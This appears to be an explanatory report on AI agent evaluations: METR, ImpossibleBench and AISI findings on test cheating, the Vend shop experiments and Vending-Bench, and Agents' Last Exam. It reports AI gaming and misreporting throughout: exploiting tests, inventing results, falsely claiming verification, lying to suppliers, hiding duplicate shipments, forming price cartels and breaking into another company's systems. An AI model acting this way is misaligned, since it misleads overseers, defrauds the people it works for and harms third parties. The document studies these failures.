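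These objections apply strongly to the figure of 65 per cent, which another employer should not expect to reproduce. They apply less to the pattern of errors, because other tests with other graders show parts of it. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) used 40 complete projects and an automated grader. Results varied considerably between models, but most recent ones did well on the structured tasks. AA-Briefcase, which uses files unrelated to Epoch, also showed that models can meet many requirements while completing very few tasks.

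Epoch's work is probably not unusually hard for agents, since much of it involves code, data and AI research, which are close to what benchmarks and developers focus on. Agents' failures at it are therefore some reason for caution about management or law, where there are fewer tests. Routine office work could still be easier, as the basic chart was, but we can't tell from Epoch's tasks whether that is true at another employer.

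Under30CEO suggests that companies try AI tools on five real tasks of their own, using the same messy files a new employee would get. This copies the most useful feature of Epoch's test, but five tasks are only enough to reveal frequent failures. An agent that succeeded at all five could still plausibly fail at up to 45 per cent of similar tasks.

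## Shortcuts in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures from the same runs, because the model had taken shortcuts in some of them and there is more than one way to score such a run. METR (2026) calls these shortcuts cheating, by which it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

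| How cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The gap may have been much smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, reports 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count.

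### How the scoring rule moves the estimate

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths, and cheats more often on the longer ones.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each scoring rule turns these runs into different success rates. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the rates then gives a different time horizon.

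| Cheating counts as | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | 60% | 20% | 5.5 hours |
| Nothing | 90% | 75% | 50% | 16 hours |
| Success | 90% | 80% | 80% | about 2,000 hours |

In the last row, the success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, so the curve reaches 50 per cent at a task length far beyond the longest one tested. This makes the estimate very sensitive to single runs. If one of the eight successful 16-hour runs had failed, the estimate would be about 90 hours instead of about 2,000.

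Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent could not have solved any of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding the runs inflates the success rate if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, because those attempts would otherwise have failed. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

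METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The lowest depends on METR having found the cheating, since any cheating run it missed still counts as a success. The lowest may also be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

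METR instead judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That is sensible, but shortcuts could have raised the other scores too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

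### What agents' logs reveal

A score alone does not reveal a shortcut, so finding one requires checking what the agent did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It used GPT-5 to flag particular kinds of behaviour in the logs from some of the benchmarks.

The paper reports eight cases on AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the web, in which an agent came across the benchmark's own answers online. In two of the three cases it describes, the agent carried on without using the answer. On SciCode, which asks for scientific algorithms, and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, other agents wrote a plausible result into their code instead of calculating it. In one CORE-Bench run, the research paper's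 code kept failing, so the agent put in invented values.

The study doesn't report how common such invented results were. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of GPT-5's flags by hand and agreed with 87 to 100 per cent of them, but those flags were for other behaviours, such as breaking an instruction. They also did not check how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

Kapoor and colleagues also found in the logs that a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the test itself. They had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results.

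More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. But most of the results come from single runs, and if extra reasoning had no effect, at least half of the comparisons would be expected to come out equal or lower, so 21 of 36 is easily consistent with no effect. For the Claude models, "high" also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is a reason to test whether extra reasoning is worthwhile, but it's weak evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy.

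### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Reading logs is slow, and people can disagree about what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids both problems by using tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. One version has a single test that expects a wrong answer, and the other has two tests that require different answers to the same question.

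The agents could see the tests and were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats. Zhong and colleagues removed any software task whose altered tests still accepted the original correct solution, which left 349 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems.

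| Model | Cheating rate on software tasks with one wrong test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |

How often models cheated depended as much on the kind of task as on the model. GPT-5 cheated on only three of the 103 short programming problems with one wrong test (2.9 per cent).

When the agents could not see the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, so nearly all the passes depended on knowing what the tests required. Only a few might have come from an agent honestly misreading a vague description, though many SWE-bench tasks have one. Hiding the tests has a drawback, because it also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks.

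Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, had the highest cheating rate. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, although they were newer and more capable. With eight models from a few developers, it is hard to separate the effect of ability from that of how each developer trains its models.

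### Whether newer models do it less

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since looked for shortcuts in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat. The rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

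These rates can't be compared with those from ImpossibleBench, because AISI's tasks normally have an honest solution. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and it thinks training methods strongly affect how often a model cheats.

Models from the same developer, tested on the same tasks, are easier to compare. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5 per cent of them, or 20 per cent when its instructions discouraged this. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, the figures were 45 and 37.5 per cent, so stronger models do not necessarily take more shortcuts.

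### How training teaches shortcuts

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a shortcut passes the check, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

A rare shortcut can therefore spread quickly. Suppose that on some hard tasks a model works honestly in 95 per cent of attempts and takes a shortcut in the other 5 per cent. Honest attempts pass 10 per cent of the time, and shortcuts pass 80 per cent of the time. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 95 pass honestly and 40 pass by a shortcut, so shortcuts make up 30 per cent of the passes. If the model learned to behave as it had in its passing attempts, it would take shortcuts 30 per cent of the time in the next round and 77 per cent in the one after. Real training changes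 a model in smaller steps, and developers try to fix checks that a model can exploit. But as long as shortcuts pass more often than honest work does, training pushes the model towards them.

The habit can persist after training because the model has no separate record of which rewards it earned for real solutions. It learned a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations, and a user's project with failing tests looks much like a training task. The user wants working software, but in training, getting the tests to pass was enough to earn the reward.

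Some evidence supports this kind of transfer. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and others in which models trained on simple tasks with exploitable checks later exploited more complex ones. In Zhong and colleagues' own tests, agents usually cheated more in a scaffold with more tools. They suspect this is because developers train models in similar scaffolds, but they did not test that explanation.

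OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of considering how the model would be graded. These signs were common on impossible coding tasks but very rare in simulations of ordinary use. If shortcuts depended on reasoning about a grader, they should be rare in ordinary use too, but a habit of taking shortcuts doesn't require such reasoning. The Decoder reports that in 40 per cent of the cases in which AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, the model's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action.

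### Inflated scores and spoiled work

Shortcuts affect a forecast by raising the benchmark score above the agent's ability and, if the agent also takes them on real tasks, by lowering its real success below its ability. Suppose two agents could each do 60 of 100 tasks properly. Agent A never takes shortcuts, while Agent B takes them on 30 tasks, including ten that it could have done properly.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
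|---|---|---|
| Tasks done properly | 60 | 50 |
| Shortcuts on tasks it could have done | 0 | 10 |
| Shortcuts on tasks it could not have done | 0 | 20 |
| Visible failures | 40 | 20 |
| Benchmark score | 60 | 80 |
| Useful work | 60 | 50 |

The benchmark overrates B's ability by 20 points and its useful work by 30, and it ranks the two agents in the wrong order. Tests that miss poor code also inflate scores, but in those cases the agent has at least attempted the task. Agents sometimes take shortcuts even on tasks that have an honest solution. Most of the suspicious passes that Zhong and colleagues examined on the original, solvable tasks were cheating attempts.

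If the evaluator counts shortcuts as failures, B scores 50, which correctly predicts its useful work if it behaves the same way on the job. METR's usual rule therefore suits employers, though it may understate what the model can do. Judging whether a model could be dangerous requires knowing its ability, which none of the three rules measures directly.

The correction works only if the evaluator finds the shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in logs. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software tasks. Asking the agent is no more reliable, since AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews runs by hand before it publishes a result. This slows its work but, as far as AISI knows, has kept cheating from raising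 its published scores.

In real work, a shortcut also does more harm than an honest failure because it looks like success. GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render is one example. OpenAI gives another from its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. OpenAI also saw the model fabricate research results. In simulations of the company's internal coding work, it went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

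OpenAI blames this partly on the model trying hard to finish the task and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The effects can reach others besides the user. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

But a model that often cheats in tests isn't necessarily worse in every kind of use. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported the work it had completed about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. An employer would need a shortcut rate from work similar to its own.

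### When a shortcut is legitimate

A good employee might take an unexpected route to a goal if the instructions leave it open, so not every such route is cheating. In a test where it handled requests for an airline, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help a customer that the written policy allowed but the test's designers had not anticipated. The test counted this as a failure, which lowered the model's score. In passages quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic praises the solution as creative problem solving but says that the same behaviour could count as gaming the rules in other contexts.

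One way to tell the two apart is to make the instructions clearer and see whether the behaviour stops. When Anthropic spelled out that the policy was meant to prevent any route to the change, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loophole, which suggests it had been following the rules as it understood them.

Zhong and colleagues similarly varied the instructions for the short programming problems that had contradictory tests. Their loosest instructions told agents to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated could claim to be obeying. Removing the demand to pass the tests made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The two models differed far more when the instructions told agents to stop and report faulty tests, which cut GPT-5's rate to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

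GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of the software tasks with contradictory tests under similarly strict instructions, so vague instructions cannot explain all the cheating. Giving the models a formal way to hand the task back to a person reduced GPT-5's rate to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

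## A shop run by Claude and the biases that training leaves

Training on flawed checks can teach an agent to take shortcuts, and other training can leave other habits. A training-induced bias is a lasting tendency in a model's choices that comes from its training rather than the task. A likely example is from 2025, when Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly by giving customers the discounts they asked for. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful was the cause, but the agent also lacked tools that a human shopkeeper would normally have.

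### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop for an hourly fee. It also played the wholesaler, without Claudius knowing.

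Anthropic shows the loss in a chart of the shop's net worth but gives no total. The steepest drop came from Claudius buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others had then asked for them too, and Claudius had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Claudius also kept losing money through discounts. It gave discount codes to people who asked for them on Slack, let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, which removes the whole profit on an item bought for $3 and priced at $4. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

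Claudius also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to remember the request. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. But it quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful items. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes.

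### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes changes to almost everything at once.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes | Also a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders, and an inventory that shows what each item cost |
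| Procedure | Claudius often quoted prices at once | Claudius had to check prices and delivery times first |
| Other agents | None | A "CEO" and an agent for custom merchandise |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though Anthropic again shows the financial results only in charts. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened delivery times, but made both more realistic. The merchandise agent made a decent profit on many of its products, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

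The CEO, an agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. The critic in the Remote Labor Index had a similar problem when it let a faked render through.

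Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, to accept a claimed result of a vote on the CEO's name, and Claudius then announced that a staff member was the company's real CEO.

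The improvement may have come partly from the customers, Anthropic's employees, who had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Agents in a similar arrangement did much worse in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where the reporters were new to the experiment. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that these agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

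### The simulated version

Andon Labs had already tested models in a simulated vending business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day, and let it run for up to 2,000 messages. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and have the machine restocked. Its score was its final net worth, including unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In that run it assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine, declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Weaker models made the same mistake about deliveries more often.

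The simulation uses a formula to model customer demand. Each product has a usual price and a normal level of sales, and sales fall as the agent's price rises above the usual one. The simulated customers can't ask for discounts on Slack, so a high score shows little about how an agent will treat people who do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five simulated runs, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money running a real shop.

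Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds some of the problems seen with the real machines. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500, but it runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Each score is an average of five runs for the models on the leaderboard and six for the three newest. The table combines that leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September. The last column compares each balance with $63,000, which is what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

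| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The leaderboard gives a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5. The $245 difference between Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.7 is therefore too small to show which does better, but Astra's lead over both is probably real. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 a year to run, against $810 for Astra, so Astra leads it by only $381 after fees.

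A general index would have been a poor predictor of the earnings in this table. Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index and on freelance projects, but earned about a third as much. The older GPT-5.5 made $7,524. Andon Labs says the best agents work at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

### Profit by unacceptable means

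Some models got those good prices by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of each can by about a quarter. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

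Agents also fixed prices with rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

A real owner might face lawsuits or lose suppliers over such conduct, but the benchmark has no penalty for either. Under the agent's instructions, only the bank balance matters. A cartel can therefore raise the score without serving the person who set the task, as a shortcut can in a coding test.

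Dishonesty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, though. GPT-6 Astra leads the table and never lied, according to Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every reasoning setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less.

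These comparisons can't show how much money the misconduct brought in, because the models differ in many other ways. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that the final result of such a benchmark alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some of the behaviour may also be specific to simulations. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real.

### Real businesses since then

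Andon Labs also put agents in charge of other real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents handled small tasks well but often prioritized pleasing customers over making money.

In 2026 the company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a shop to run in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a budget of $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so the first year's rent alone would come to $90,000. Another of the company's agents, Mona, has made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and lost money on a publicity event, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, but the sales figure doesn't show whether the business is succeeding without a figure for its costs.

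In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own online businesses and try to make real money. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, with total losses of $2,742. Five had made 12 sales between them, and the other ten had made none. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these early losses may not last. But the agents had to find their own customers, whereas the simulation supplies them.

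### Agreement and concession

Developers commonly train chat models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a reward, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that get high rewards. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, this process can give the chat model a strong tendency to agree with users.

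Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training usually includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives the agreeable one with odds of

1.5^(1/β) to 1

With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model agrees 98 per cent of the time. Real training does not reach this ideal exactly, but it pushes in the same direction.

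Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one experiment, they asked factual questions and then questioned the assistants' answers, even correct ones. The assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. In data of the kind used for training, people also tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

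A shopkeeper with this habit would agree to requests for discounts. That fits Claudius well, including how it agreed to end the discounts when one employee objected and brought them back when others asked. It also fits the second phase, in which Sonnet 4 and 4.5 still gave in to employees.

The newest models behave differently in the simulation, where Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 often refuse to give customers refunds. So the bias is not a fixed feature of language models. But these refusals are weak evidence that a model would resist Anthropic's employees, who argued for months and tried one trick after another, while an unhappy customer in the simulation sends an email.

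### Greedy choice

Finding the best product to sell means trying products that may turn out badly. A greedy agent keeps choosing whatever has done best so far, so it can miss a better option that it has hardly tried. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a simple game in which the model repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward.

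A standard strategy gives each option the score

average payoff so far + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of choices made so far, *n* is how often the agent has tried this option, and *c* sets how much it explores. Take *c* as 1 and suppose that after 21 choices one option has averaged 0.6 over 20 tries and another paid 0.5 on its only try. Their scores are about 0.99 and 2.24, so the agent should try the second again. A greedy agent would stay with the first.

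The researchers explained such a rule to the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, and had it reason in writing before each choice. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the greedy option in 58 per cent of cases and the best option under the rule in only 21 per cent.

Claudius did something similar when it announced the end of discounts and kept giving them, though agreement bias explains that at least as well. Its reluctance to change prices is closer to the experiment. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current agents, so the percentages should not be applied to them. The leading agents on Vending-Bench 2 look for better suppliers, whereas a purely greedy agent would stop at the first one that worked.

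### The first offer

Buying agents can also lose money by accepting an offer too soon. Suppose five sellers each quote a random price between $1 and $2, with every price equally likely. On average, the first quote is $1.50 and the lowest is about $1.17, so an agent that always takes the first overpays by about 33 cents.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The models tested included GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Microsoft reports that all of them were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

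Some agents in Vending-Bench 2 have had a similar weakness. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid $2.40 for cans of soda, according to Futurism. Newer models negotiate harder, and Opus 5.5 invents rival quotes. But a model could negotiate well with one supplier by email and still be biased when choosing among several offers that arrive at different times.

Microsoft's experiment also does not establish what causes the bias. A model may have learned in training to finish a request as soon as it can, or the set-up may have given it too little reason to wait. Running the same models with an instruction to collect several offers first would help separate these two explanations.

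### Tools, memory or training

Missing tools clearly explain part of Claudius's losses, but not all of its mistakes. In the first phase, it had no inventory showing what it had paid for an item, so it could easily sell below cost. But the onion contract and the false election came after the upgrade, and no customer database would have prevented them. Cash, the CEO, also had rules about profit margins but still approved most requests for leniency.

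Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. It reports that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, which suggests that Claudius could refuse them but tended not to, as we would expect if training had biased it. But the discounts could also have come from a scaffold that lacked the right instructions. The results don't settle which explanation is right, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and supervision together, and never ran the same shop with two versions of a model that differed only in training.

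Full memory is harder to rule out as the reason models stop selling than Backlund and Petersson suggest. They found a correlation of only 0.17, across nine models, between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. That figure depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full and may have been run only once, since its average and worst results are identical. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even so, full memory may not be why the models stopped, because an agent that does little each day will both fill its memory later and keep selling longer.

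They also tested the effect of memory more directly by giving GPT-4o mini different amounts of it, and the agents with more memory did worse. They tested only one small model, with five runs at each setting, and the results varied widely, but they suggest that more memory alone would not have saved the business.

The controlled studies avoid most of these problems. An assistant that abandons a correct answer can see the whole conversation, and a model that works out the best option but picks another has the tools and information it needs. Schmied and colleagues also trained smaller Gemma 2 models further with reinforcement learning, after which the models explored more and acted on their own reasoning more often. Further training can therefore reduce the greedy habit, but this result does not show which part of the earlier training produced it.

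None of these experiments measures how much money a bias costs a shop. Researchers could measure this by comparing two versions of a model, one of them trained to refuse bad deals, with both given the second phase's tools and the same persistent customers. They would also have to check that the version trained to refuse bad deals didn't protect its profits by refusing refunds it owed customers.

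## Long tasks, where planning and execution fail

An agent can fail a long task by executing a step badly, or by executing every step of a poor plan well. Scores on short tasks mostly measure how well an agent executes individual steps. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, has tasks long enough for both kinds of failure. The best agent completed 24 per cent of its public tasks in June 2026, and by late November the best agent completed 46 per cent of a revised set.

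### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including manufacturing, radiology, law and film effects. More than 250 practitioners worked on it, and many uploaded projects of their own that had taken days or weeks. About 150 tasks are public, and the rest stay private so that developers cannot train on them.

The agent works for up to five hours on a virtual computer that has the profession's own software, and can use a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. It reads the input files, saves its work in an output folder and never sees the expert's reference solution. Ordinary code scores 93 per cent of the types of task, and a language model scores the others by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. Most scoring rules begin with a condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, if an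 agent plans a path for a cutting tool that would cause a collision, it scores zero however accurate the shape.

The public tasks fall into three slightly overlapping tiers. The table shows the June results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, the best combination of model and scaffold overall.

| Tier | Tasks | Contents | Completed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
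| Near-Term | 67 | Work that agents could already partly do | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from every field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The same agent scored 82 per cent on the shorter tasks of Terminal-Bench, but completed 23 per cent of the tasks in the part of Agents' Last Exam that also needs only a command line.

Scores have risen since. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, that covers a revised set of 122 tasks. Two of the leading models on it also appear on Snorkel AI's previous leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, which used 147 tasks.

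| Model | Previous set | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not listed among the leaders | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | not listed among the leaders | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% |

Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on the revised set and GPT-6 Astra eight points higher, so the revised set is probably easier, and the rise from 24 to 46 per cent overstates the progress since June. The order of the top four models means little, because with 122 tasks the 95 per cent interval for Gemini 4 Carbon runs from about 37 to 55 per cent, which includes the other three models' scores. The newer leaderboard doesn't give results by tier, so it is unclear how well agents now do on the hardest tasks.

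### Finished work with parts missing

Sun and colleagues describe several runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 submitted plainly incomplete work. One task was to transcribe an orchestral recording for 27 instruments and deliver a printable score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot. The agent exported the MIDI file, but the evaluation found no sign of the other two, and the run scored zero. In another run, the agent had to reproduce a 13.6-second animation and submitted about four seconds.

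An agent that can operate professional music software can easily check that three files exist, so failures like this are weak evidence about ability. A scaffold could prevent many of them by blocking submission until every required file is in the folder.

A count would miss some failures. In a third run, the agent had nine chest X-rays, each with two readers' proposed outlines of a collapsed area of lung, and had to choose the better outline. It examined only a few of the images in detail and chose the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb. It then submitted complete tables for all nine cases and scored 33 per cent. Because the tables were complete, a reader could tell only from the log that the agent had skipped most of the work.

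Leaving work unfinished was a common cause of failure for Opus 4.7, but not the most common.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Missing specialist knowledge | 25% |
| Stopping early or omitting deliverables | 17% |
| Output in the wrong format or place | 10% |
| Faulty code or calculation | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble with graphical programs | 4% |

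Sun and colleagues did not count a strategy as wrong if the mistake came from ignorance of the field, so missing knowledge explains a quarter of the failures. That does not fit their conclusion that specialist knowledge is the main bottleneck. Wrong strategies and unfinished work together explain 47 per cent, about twice the 22 per cent from poor execution (wrong formats, faulty code and trouble with graphical programs).

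The exact shares are uncertain because one language model summarised each failed run, another, GPT-4o, sorted the summaries, and the paper gives no error rate for either step. A wrong strategy is also hard to distinguish from ignorance. For example, Sun and colleagues treat writing scripts instead of opening the intended software as a fault. But in the talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), two of the benchmark's creators mention biology tasks on which agents ignored the 3D brain viewer, read the files directly and passed.

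### The arithmetic of execution

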